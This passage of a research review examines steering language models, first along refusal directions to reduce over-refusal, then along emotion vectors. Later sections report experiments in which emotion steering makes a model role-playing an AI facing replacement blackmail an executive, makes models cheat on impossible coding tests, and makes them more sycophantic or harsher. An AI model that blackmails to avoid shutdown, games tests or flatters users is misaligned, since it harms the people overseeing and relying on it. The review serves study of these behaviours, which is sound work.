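| Ridge | 27.1% | 82% | 67.1% | 87% |
| Weighted | 55.0% | 91% | 33.7% | 84% |
| Weighted ridge | 47.4% | 90% | 23.8% | 99% |

The two unweighted methods removed more political refusals with the narrow data but did much worse with the varied data. Both weighted methods improved, but only the weighted ridge version also kept the refusal rate on harmful requests at its original 99%. The next table gives every score before and after steering with that version, including scores for two smaller Qwen3 models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

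| Test | 4B, no written reasoning | 4B, with reasoning | 80B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions refused | 89.12% → 32.65% | 81.47% → 34.71% | 92.35% → 23.82% |
| Harmful requests refused | 99% → 55% | 98% → 78% | 99% → 99% |
| GSM8K | 93.40% → 93.63% | 95.00% → 95.07% | 96.66% → 96.13% |
| HumanEval | 73.78% → 73.17% | 87.20% → 86.59% | 95.73% → 93.90% |
| IFEval | 83.92% → 83.36% | 85.77% → 87.99% | 88.54% → 88.54% |
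| MMLU-Pro engineering | 61.61% → 61.20% | 66.77% → 66.15% | 76.88% → 67.70% |
| MMLU-Pro health | 67.24% → 66.14% | 67.11% → 67.48% | 75.06% → 75.31% |
| MMLU-Pro philosophy | 58.72% → 59.32% | 55.31% → 57.11% | 72.95% → 69.54% |

The 80B model's engineering score fell 9.2 points, which is too much to be sampling error on 969 questions. All eight combinations of method and data lowered that score, by about 2 to 9 points. The GSM8K score barely changed, but those problems are so easy for this model that a moderate loss of skill might not show. The 3.4-point drop in philosophy and the three-problem drop on HumanEval could both be chance. The researchers tested only three of MMLU-Pro's subjects, so they could have missed similar losses in the others.

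The 4B models kept their general ability but lost many warranted refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a larger model represents different kinds of refusal more separately. That may be right, but the 80B model also had a different architecture, and the researchers steered it at 16 layers, compared with the four and two layers they steered in the smaller models.

Steering may also have removed more refusals than intended. The researchers thought it reasonable for a model to refuse 30% to 40% of the political questions, because some of them could count as incitement to insurrection. After steering, the 80B model refused 23.8%. The researchers did not check whether its new answers were true.

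Reversing the sign of the same vector raised the model's refusal rate on world politics prompts from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general prompts. Pushing that rate towards 100% made the model refuse most general prompts as well.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Both Wang, Hu and colleagues and García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that a well-chosen direction can separate wanted from unwanted refusals. Their evidence is good for plain requests, where models answered far more of the questions they had wrongly refused, and the best settings left refusals of harmful requests almost unchanged. This may be enough for a model that only trusted staff use.

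Goyal and Daumé argue that tests on ordinary prompts cannot establish that steering reliably separates unwanted refusals from warranted ones. The evidence supports them for models of up to 8 billion parameters, where a method designed to protect warranted refusals passed the ordinary test but failed the harder one. The question remains open for the 80B model, because that result rests on 100 plainly harmful requests and García-Ferrero and colleagues did not test manipulated ones.

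A decisive test would compare three versions of the same model: one unsteered, one steered, and one in which a prompt or fine-tuning had reduced over-refusal by the same amount. The third version would help separate the effect of steering from that of answering more borderline requests, which might make any model easier to manipulate. The researchers would fix the steering direction and strength in advance, then give all three versions the same manipulated requests, of kinds not used to build or tune the vector. Several hundred distinct harmful requests would be better than many versions of the same 100.

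If the steered model were as safe as the unsteered one, within a margin agreed beforehand, that would be strong evidence that steering can separate unwanted refusals from warranted ones. If the steered model became less safe but the prompted or fine-tuned versions did not, the cause would be steering. If those versions became just as unsafe as the steered model, the likely cause would be the lower refusal rate itself, and a better steering direction might not help.

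## How are emotions located in a model and turned up or down?

Researchers can find a refusal direction by comparing requests that a model refuses with requests it answers. Emotion is harder to isolate because almost any text has some emotional tone, and sad stories differ from happy ones in plot and vocabulary as well as mood. A method for finding emotion vectors therefore needs a suitable comparison and a way to remove differences unrelated to emotion.

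### Anthropic's story method

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, starting with 171 emotion words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".

The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 overall. Every emotion has the same topics, so the subject matter largely cancels when one average is subtracted from another. They also read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the emotion was present.

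Next, they recorded the activations at each layer and averaged them over every token from the 50th onwards. A story may take a few sentences to establish its mood, so including the opening would have weakened the emotion's signal in the average. Averaging over many tokens also keeps the resulting vector from depending on a single word.

They then subtracted the average over all the emotions. If mₑ is the average activation for emotion e:

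vₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁)/171

Subtracting the average of the emotion vectors removes what all the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction about someone with feelings. The 171 resulting vectors add up to zero, so each one captures how an emotion differs from the others, not from having no emotion. For example, the calm vector makes the word "relax" more likely and "desperate" less likely, so adding it is not the same as making the text neutral.

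The last step removes ordinary variation between texts. The researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which they vary most. They took enough components, u₁ to uₖ, to account for half the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

v′ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (uₖ·v)uₖ

This step is directional ablation applied to the steering vector instead of the activation. Suppose v = (3, 1) and neutral texts vary mainly along the second axis, perhaps because some contain more dialogue than others. Removing that axis from v leaves (3, 0). The main findings also held without this step, but the readings fluctuated more from token to token.

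Sofroniew and colleagues think some accidental differences probably remain. Since Claude wrote the stories, the vectors also reflect Claude's associations with each emotion, and these may be more stereotyped than what people feel or write.

### What do the vectors respond to?

A vector made from stories might detect only the style of those stories. To test for this, the researchers measured how far activations extended along each vector on a large collection of other documents. The values were highest on passages that expressed the matching emotion. The researchers also identified the tokens that each vector makes more likely, which for the sadness vector included "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

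A vector that only detects emotional words could still pass those checks. A harder test used 12 messages that described a situation, such as a dog's death or a child's first steps, without naming the emotion. The matching vectors were generally the most active. In another test, a user says that they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for more. Only the number changes, so the user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. Sofroniew and colleagues also confirmed that adding a vector makes the model write text with the corresponding emotion.

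The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is currently reading or about to write. When a user's mood differed from the mood of a suitable reply, activations just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion better (a correlation of 0.87) than activations at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The same vectors represented the current speaker's emotions whether the speaker was a human or an AI, while a nearly perpendicular set represented the emotions of the other participant in the conversation. Steering with the story vectors therefore seems to strengthen the current speaker's emotion.

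The researchers also looked for a lasting mood that a character has throughout a conversation but doesn't show. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions was present, and it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

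Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people feeling an emotion. They stress that these patterns do not imply that Claude has subjective experience, and their study does not address whether it does.

### The valence and arousal plane

Among the 171 vectors, those for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, point in similar directions, while those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. The first principal component accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates quiet emotions from intense ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66.

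Psychologists have long arranged emotions by valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that even a simple numerical representation of the emotion words would show a similar structure, which makes the match less remarkable. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find emotion features that were likewise organised by valence and arousal and could steer the emotional tone of a model's text.

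In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the valence and arousal axes directly and steered along them. They used GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Their count of 211,225 labelled samples probably includes several people's labels for the same comment. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation on neutral comments from the average on comments labelled with only that emotion.

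They then asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word from −1 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave anger a valence of −0.67 and an arousal of 0.87, and gave sadness −0.80 and −0.60. To find the direction that best matched the valence ratings, they described each emotion vector by its position along the main principal components and chose weights β to minimise:

‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Z holds the positions, y holds the ratings, and the second term penalizes large weights, which would make the result depend too much on a few emotions. Combining the components using the resulting weights gives the valence axis. Sun and colleagues found the arousal axis in the same way, then adjusted the two axes to make them perpendicular.

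For the 27 emotions, positions along the axes correlated at 0.97 with the model's valence ratings and 0.87 with its arousal ratings. These figures overstate the fit because the method chose the axes to match those same ratings. For 44,728 English words that people had rated, the correlations were 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. The researchers point out that how intense a word seems depends on its context, which a single word lacks.

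Steering tests the axes more directly. Sun and colleagues gave Llama 130 neutral prompts, such as describing someone opening a letter, and a separate model scored the valence and arousal of the responses from 1 to 5. Without steering, valence averaged 3.05 and arousal 3.29. The table shows the changes at the strongest setting, 0.45.

| Steering direction | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
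| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More intense | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Less intense | Negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the arousal axis changes the text's intensity without making it more or less pleasant. But steering towards pleasantness raised arousal as much as steering along the arousal axis did. The researchers note that people also tend to rate very pleasant or unpleasant language as more intense. Making text calmer had the smallest effect of the four changes, so calm seems harder to add than excitement, at least along this axis.

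The largest changes may also come partly from broken text. In separate tests on refusal, fewer than 2% of Llama's outputs were abnormal at strengths up to 0.20. At 0.45, the share was 29% to 71% when steering along the arousal axis and 84% to 94% when steering towards unpleasantness. If the neutral prompts were affected similarly, much of the 0.73 fall in valence was measured on broken text.

This work also independently tests whether Anthropic's findings hold in open models. The circular arrangement of emotions appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. As in Claude, emotions differed mainly in valence, and Llama's first component had a correlation of up to 0.89 with it. But no single component in Llama had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal, so the researchers had to combine several. The Qwen models needed steering about seven times as strong as Llama did, though this may partly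 be because their activation vectors are longer, rather than because they resist steering more. The replication is inexact because the emotion vectors came from Reddit comments instead of generated stories.

### How does the emotion look to readers?

Konen and colleagues introduced a simpler method called style vectors in 2024. To make a vector for an emotion, they averaged a model's activations on sentences labelled with that emotion and subtracted the average for the other emotions. They judged the results with automatic classifiers. Diallo and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later tested the method with human readers. They built their vectors from the GoEmotions dataset, after sorting its labels into six basic emotions and a neutral category.

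The next table shows readers' average ratings of the target emotion and of how comprehensible the text was, both from 0 to 7.

| Strength | Anger | Clarity | Disgust | Clarity | Fear | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.35 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

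Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of about 0.15, which barely affects clarity, but the emotions are still faint at that strength, with average ratings of about 2 out of 7 or less. A strength of 0.25 may be a better compromise for fear, because its rating nearly doubles while clarity falls by only half a point. Going from 0.25 to 0.35 isn't worthwhile for disgust, because its rating rises by only 0.3 points while clarity falls by 1.9.

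Joy started higher, at 2.6, since the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful. It peaked at 4.6 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.8. Sadness rose from 1.4 to 3.7 and also fell at the strongest setting. The joy and sadness texts were more coherent than those for the other emotions. Steering did not work for surprise, whose score fell from 1.5 to 1.2.

The dataset had 5,839 surprised comments, compared with only 814 fearful and 881 disgusted ones, yet fear and disgust were the easiest emotions to add, so a shortage of examples does not explain the failure with surprise. Sorting 27 labels into six categories may have grouped quite different reactions under surprise. Surprise is also usually brief. In Claude, the "surprised" vector became active as the model detected that a user had forgotten to attach a file, so steering at a constant strength throughout a text may imitate surprise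 poorly.

Steering towards anger, disgust or fear also lowered the joy readers perceived, from about 2.4 to below 0.6. That makes sense if the vectors differ mainly in valence, since steering towards any unpleasant emotion would also steer away from pleasant ones.

Steering can change the content of a text as well as its tone. Asked to describe a typical family day in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon at breakfast, spaghetti at dinner and comedies on television. With an anger vector at 0.2, it described a mother who washes everything by hand because she can't afford a washing machine, and children who wear the same clothes every day. The narrator never sounds furious, but the model made the text angrier by inventing hardships. Inventing details like these would be a serious fault in a news summary or a reply to a customer.

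### Can steering change the tone but keep the meaning?

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, designed a method called EmoVec to avoid such changes. They wrote 160 scenarios for each of eight emotions and used half of them to build that emotion's vector. The model answered each scenario once neutrally and once with the emotion, and they subtracted the neutral activations from the emotional ones. Because both answers concern the same situation, the subtraction removes much of the subject matter.

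Two further steps should remove the remaining content, but the first, as published, subtracts the average shift for each emotion, which is usually the emotion vector itself. Suppose that three anger scenarios produce shifts of (5, 1), (5, 0) and (5, −1), where the first number represents anger. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), which removes the anger and keeps only the differences between scenarios. The second step removes the largest of these differences across all the emotions, and the final vector is the main direction of what is left.

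The code may do something different from what the paper describes. A plot shows the cleaned shifts forming a separate cluster for each emotion, which couldn't happen if every emotion had an average of zero. The steering results may still be sound, but they are not good evidence that the cleaning works as described.

EmoVec edits only the final layer. Yong and colleagues chose it because a classifier could best tell posts by people with depression from other posts using activations from the last part of the network. Being easy to read there does not make an emotion easy to change there, but the choice has an interesting consequence. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation h with a vector w for that token. Leaving out a final rescaling, the edited score is:

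w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The added term is the same for every prompt, so steering at the final layer is close to giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. No later layers can turn the edit into a different plan for the sentence, which might help preserve the meaning. The emotion can still build up, because each chosen word affects those that follow.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the strength of the emotion from 0 to 100. The researchers also compared the meaning of steered and unsteered responses, using numerical representations of the sentences and, separately, GPT-4o's judgement. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

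| Strength | Emotion | Sentence similarity | Judged similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.92 | 91 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.89 | 87 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.80 | 77 |

Steering clearly intensified the emotion, but the meaning drifted further as the strength increased. Some of the drift may come from randomness in word selection rather than steering, since even two unsteered responses to the same scenario would differ. A perfect score for no steering makes sense only if each response is compared with itself. Comparing pairs of unsteered responses would have given a fairer baseline.

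The emotion scores were also high from the start, because the scenarios already called for emotion. In one, the user's partner has spent much of their emergency savings without asking, and the model must say how it feels inside. Strengthening an emotion already present in a reply is easier than adding one to a neutral text such as a shopping list. In Qwen2.5-7B, disgust had the lowest score before steering and rose the most, from 55 to 78. In the largest model tested, with about 70 billion parameters, sadness rose from 61 to 91 but trust did not change.

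A fixed strength won't suit every request, so Yong and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the strength for each one. On 500 mental health questions, this network raised Qwen2.5-7B's emotional richness score from 66 to 79, while its completeness score stayed at about 85. A language model gave these scores too, and nobody tested whether the replies would help a distressed person.

### Emotion circuits

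All these methods add a vector to the whole residual stream. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the parts of the network that produce each emotion. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. Llama-3.2-3B responded to all 480 versions in each of six emotions, and the researchers compared its activations across emotions for the same event.

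Each unit, or neuron, in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Its contribution to an emotion is therefore:

contribution = activity × (neuron's vector · emotion direction)

Researchers switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much of the emotion disappeared. A few parts of the model produced most of the emotion. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened it, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

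The researchers then assembled a circuit of about 560 neurons and attention heads for each emotion. Different emotions shared few neurons but nearly half their heads. To turn an emotion up, the researchers raised the activity of its circuit by the amount that normally distinguishes that emotion from the others. They tested this on 480 new events and compared it with two other methods. One added ordinary emotion vectors at ten layers, and the other gave the model an instruction such as "always reply in anger". Replies had to be at most two sentences long.

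The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged that the style matched the emotion. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit results use double strength.

| Emotion | Llama: instruction | Llama: vector | Llama: circuit | Qwen: instruction | Qwen: vector | Qwen: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100% | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1% | 18% |
| Sadness | 100% | 96% | 100% | 87% | 5% | 57% |
| Happiness | 97% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 93% | 87% |
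| Fear | 100% | 97% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 41% |
| Surprise | 98% | 68% | 100% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Disgust | 99% | 94% | 100% | 88% | 4% | 100% |
| Average | 99.0% | 91.2% | 99.7% | 91.7% | 32.5% | 66.2% |

In Llama, circuits scored highest, but they beat a plain instruction by less than one percentage point. In Qwen, the instruction was clearly better. The judge checked only whether the style matched, so these scores do not measure how well the replies were written.

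### Why did negative emotions fail in Qwen?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's safety training makes it resist negative emotions. I doubt this is the full explanation, because the same model replied angrily 96% of the time when told to, and its disgust circuit worked every time. Training might block one way of producing an emotion but not another, though the experiment does not test this.

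Another possible explanation is that an emotion is easier to add when it suits the situation. With circuit steering, Qwen expressed sadness in 96% of replies about bad outcomes but only 32% of replies about good ones. Anger was also more common when the outcome was bad (39% versus 8%), while happiness was less common (60% versus 100%). This may be why EmoVec could make the same Qwen model angrier, since its scenarios already included a reason for anger.

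The vectors might also have done better if the researchers had tuned the strength and the choice of layers separately for Qwen. Testing different strengths and layers on versions of Qwen with and without safety training would help separate these explanations. Diallo and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which they found easier to steer than the standard one. Their success with fear and disgust may therefore not carry over to ordinary chat models.

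Which emotions are easy to steer also differs between studies, depending on the model and the method. Steering toward happiness worked reliably in both models tested by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Steering toward surprise failed with style vectors. With ordinary vectors, surprise was the weakest emotion in Llama but one of the easiest in Qwen.

### Is it better just to ask?

For a short reply in a single emotion, prompting the model is usually at least as good as adding a vector. Prompting did better on average in both models that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested. Xenos and colleagues had more mixed results, with refined vectors beating prompts on two of three models, so how a vector is built can determine which method works better.

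Diallo and colleagues argue that the real advantage of steering is fine control, since changing one number can make a text slightly or extremely sad. Their ratings rise fairly smoothly with steering strength for most emotions, but they did not test prompts such as "sound slightly sad" and "sound extremely sad". A fair comparison would have people rate both steered and prompted texts for emotion and clarity.

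Steering might compare more favourably with instructions in long conversations. An instruction has little time to weaken in a two-sentence reply. Over a long text, an instruction to stay calm could fade, as the safety instruction did in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiments, while an edit applied at every token would continue to act.

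## Does emotion steering change decisions and task performance as well as tone?

Steering with an emotion vector might change only a model's wording. For example, a customer service model could apologise more warmly and still refuse the same refunds. To test whether steering also changes decisions, researchers steer models in situations that require a choice, such as whether to threaten someone, cheat on a test or answer a harmful request.

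### Blackmail in a simulated company

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play Alex, an AI assistant that reads a fictional company's email. The emails reveal that a new AI system will soon replace Alex and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Alex can leave the matter alone or threaten to expose Kyle. The researchers steered the model throughout and expressed steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length.

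| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Desperate, +0.05 | 72% |
| Calm, −0.05 | 66% |
| Desperate, −0.05 | 0% |
| Calm, +0.05 | 0% |

Steering also changed the model's written reasoning. Without steering, the model usually concluded that it had too little evidence to act, but with desperation added, it argued that threatening Kyle was its only chance of survival.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. The happy and sad vectors both lowered the blackmail rate, so an unpleasant mood is not enough to cause blackmail. Removing nervousness raised the rate, and the model then wrote confidently and expressed few moral doubts. The rate rose with anger up to a strength of about 0.025, then fell. At 0.1, the model angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten Kyle with. Removing a lot of calm often had the same result. The blackmail rate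 can therefore fall even when the model's behaviour gets worse.

The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released model was so aware of being tested that it wouldn't blackmail anyone in this scenario. The experiment shows that emotion vectors can cause blackmail in a closely related model, but not how the released model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

Sofroniew and colleagues treat results like these as evidence of functional emotions. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compares that claim with what emotions do in living things, where they also determine what seems relevant or threatening. A change in the blackmail rate is much stronger evidence about how the model responds to a situation than about how it interprets one.

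### Cheating on impossible tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. Increasing the strength of the desperate vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the calm vector over the same range lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

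In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. It sometimes cheated by writing a program that checked ten entries of a list that could have 100,000, assumed the rest followed the same pattern, and used a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers. Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time. Adding desperation or removing calm at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, and the opposite edits lowered it to 0%.

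When desperation was added, the transcript read like ordinary, methodical problem-solving, with no obvious sign of emotion. Removing calm did leave signs, such as words in capitals and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat. A monitor that looks for distress in a model's text could therefore miss some cases where an emotion vector is changing the model's decisions.

Other models also have emotion vectors, but finding them doesn't show whether they affect behaviour. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found a valence axis about as clear as Claude's in the open models Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but left steering to future work.

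Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, did steer other models. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests and told it not to edit the tests. Besides desperation, they tried a direction they call task badness, which they made from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, going badly or well. The stories contained no cheating or emotional words. The table shows how often the model cheated when the researchers subtracted each direction at a strength of 0.25.

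| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

A random direction left the rate unchanged. On a second task, adding desperation raised cheating from 41% to 83%. These results come from another company's model, so they are good independent support for Anthropic's finding. But subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious link to cheating, lowered the rate by 14 points. Some of the 33-point drop from subtracting desperation may therefore come from something that many emotion vectors share.

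The researchers then split task badness into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder. At equal strength, subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder cut it only to 70%. The emotional part resembled a blend of desperation, overwhelm, shame and frustration, and subtracting it reduced cheating more than subtracting desperation alone.

These edits were far larger than the changes that occur without steering. In the ten turns before the model cheated, the component of its activations along the task badness direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' length. The edit was 25% of that length, or about ten times the rise. Natural changes along this direction probably explain only part of the model's cheating.

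The results were less consistent in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, adding task badness increased cheating on one test and subtracting it reduced cheating. On another test, neither task badness nor desperation had any effect. It was unclear in that test whether the model was allowed to open a competitor's file, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the direction matters only when the model recognises that it is cheating.

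A much smaller experiment had even more mixed results. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, describes steering Gemma-2-2B with vectors for calm and confidence together. The model had failed a coding test seven times, would be shut down if it failed again, and could take a forbidden shortcut.

| Shortcut | No steering | Calm and confident, −0.15 | Calm and confident, +0.15 |
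|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that fakes a pass | 26% | 4% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 0% | 8% |
| Report a false pass to a server | 56% | Not tested | 43% |

In the first row, calm and confidence increased cheating, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But the calm vector alone barely changed the cheating rate (22% at +0.15), and its cosine similarity with the confident vector was 0.88, so both may mostly represent pleasantness. In the second row, steering in either direction reduced cheating, which suggests that the edit disrupted the model's approach rather than acting through a particular emotion.

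Each figure comes from only 50 responses, and two language models that judged the responses agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. LessWrong's automated system also rejected the post under a rule against text written with a language model. I would give the post little weight, except as a warning that one scenario is not enough to establish what an emotion does.

The post's negative result is more useful. A trained probe could usually distinguish cheating responses from honest ones in the same condition, but subtracting the probe's direction did not reliably reduce cheating, so a direction that predicts misconduct may not help prevent it.

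### Preferences, flattery and harshness

Emotion vectors also change what a model says it would prefer to do. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from formatting tables to helping with fraud, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. They then steered the model only while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The usual Elo formula converts a gap of D points into a probability of winning:

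P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

If Claude liked two activities equally without steering, then steering one towards bliss would make Claude choose it about 77% of the time, and steering it towards hostility would reduce that to about 15%. The steering strength was 0.5, ten times that in the main blackmail results, but it was applied to far fewer tokens. These are only stated preferences, since Claude did not have to carry out any of the activities.

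Adding a calm vector looks like a good remedy for blackmail and cheating, but it also made Claude more sycophantic, meaning that Claude agreed with users when it should have corrected them. Adding happy or loving vectors had the same effect. Subtracting these vectors made Claude less sycophantic but needlessly harsh. Adding desperation, anger or fear vectors also made it harsher but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

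In one test, a user says their paintings predict the future and that they are now scared to paint disasters. The unsteered model politely explains coincidence and suggests sealing a dated painting as a test. With the loving vector added at 0.1, the model encourages the user to see the paintings as a gift. With the loving vector subtracted, it rejects the idea more bluntly than usual. With calm subtracted, it swears at the user and demands that they see a psychiatrist at once. So a developer who added calm to prevent cheating would also have to test whether the model still corrected people's mistakes.

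Describing an emotional situation in the prompt may affect decisions less than steering does. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), models read an emotional scene, then played a card game in which players gradually learn which decks lose money. Emotion did not significantly bias their choices on average, although anger made some models less sensitive to penalties. This doesn't contradict the steering results, because the task and models were different.

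### Refusal along the valence and arousal axes

If emotions differ mainly in pleasantness (valence) and intensity (arousal), two axes might replace dozens of emotion vectors. Sun and colleagues tested their two axes on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The results for arousal in Llama-3.1-8B are below, along with the share of probability the model assigned to typical refusal words at the start of its answer.

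| Arousal steering | Probability of a refusal word first | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

Steering toward lower arousal increased refusals, while higher arousal reduced them. Steering along random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than 2 or 3 points. Valence also affected refusal, but less consistently across prompt sets.

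The effects were largest at a steering strength of 0.45, where raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests to 5%, and lowering it raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 8% to 86%. But many outputs there were abnormal, and a garbled answer to a harmful request does not count as a refusal. The results at 0.10 are more trustworthy, but the effects are much smaller.

Raising arousal lowered Qwen3-14B's refusals of harmful requests from 89.5% to 67.0%, and lowering arousal raised them to 95.5%. Only 0.5% of outputs were abnormal at either extreme. Raising arousal also lowered Qwen3-8B's refusals to 67.0%, but this is weaker evidence because 17% of outputs were abnormal.

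Steering arousal also affected sycophancy. Sun and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion. On political questions, Llama chose the user's answer 78% of the time without steering, 84% with arousal raised by 0.30, and 61% with it lowered by the same amount. On questions about language research, lowering arousal reduced agreement from 97% to 84%. On philosophy questions, the rate stayed between 65% and 71%.

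The decreases in agreement are harder to interpret than the increases, because a confused model that chose at random would also agree less often. On the language research questions, steering towards either pleasantness or unpleasantness reduced agreement, which fits that explanation. Random answers can't explain the rise from 78% to 84%, though it is small.

### Can word choice explain the changes?

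Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call lexical mediation. Words that usually begin a refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the model's emotional space. Words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Here" and "Yes", lie closer to the pleasant side. Steering changes how likely the model is to open with each kind of word, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening.

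Lexical mediation is plausible because refusals are so uniform. About 77% of Llama's refusals contained "I can't", and none of its helpful answers did. The table above shows that refusal words and refusals rise and fall together. Lexical mediation also fits what happened when the researchers put bad news, such as "Your friend Bob is sick", before a request. The activations moved towards unpleasantness and low arousal, and the prefix with the largest shift raised refusals by 30%.

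But most of this evidence would look the same if steering first changed the model's decision, because a model that is about to refuse will favour words that begin a refusal. To test whether the words themselves matter, Sun and colleagues recorded the scores of 21 typical words at the start of the answer and froze them for the rest of it.

| Scores frozen | No steering | Arousal −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
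| None | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| 21 random words | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| 21 typical words | 26.0% | 44.0% |

Freezing the typical words removed most refusals, so the model's usual way of refusing depends on them. This is not very surprising, because the model can't write "I can't" if its score for "can't" stays at the level appropriate for the first word.

The experiment is weaker evidence that steering works through these words. When the words' scores were frozen, steering still raised refusals from 26% to 44%. This more than doubled the odds of refusal, whereas steering raised the odds by about 40% when nothing was frozen. If steering acted only by changing these scores later in the answer, freezing them should have removed its effect. Steering may already have changed the scores at the start, before they were frozen, or it may also work in other ways. Sun and colleagues do not claim that word choice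 is the only mechanism.

In Sun and colleagues' measurements, refusal words averaged −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while helpful words averaged 0.012 and about 0. The gap in valence is about three times the gap in arousal, so valence steering should have affected refusal more, but arousal steering controlled it more consistently. They also state that the line between the two groups lies at 256 degrees, which would mean the groups differ mostly in arousal, but the averages imply about 197 degrees.

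Lexical mediation fits the results for single-emotion vectors even less well. Adding the excitement vector at 0.20 raised refusals from 86.5% to 94.0%, although lexical mediation predicts fewer refusals because excitement is pleasant and intense. The joy vector raised them to 95.5%, and the anger, disgust, fear and sadness vectors raised them as well. One possible reason is that all six vectors contain whatever makes a text emotional at all, because the researchers made each one by subtracting neutral comments from emotional ones. That shared part might encourage refusal. Their method for finding the two axes removes the average of the emotion vectors, which also removes the shared part.

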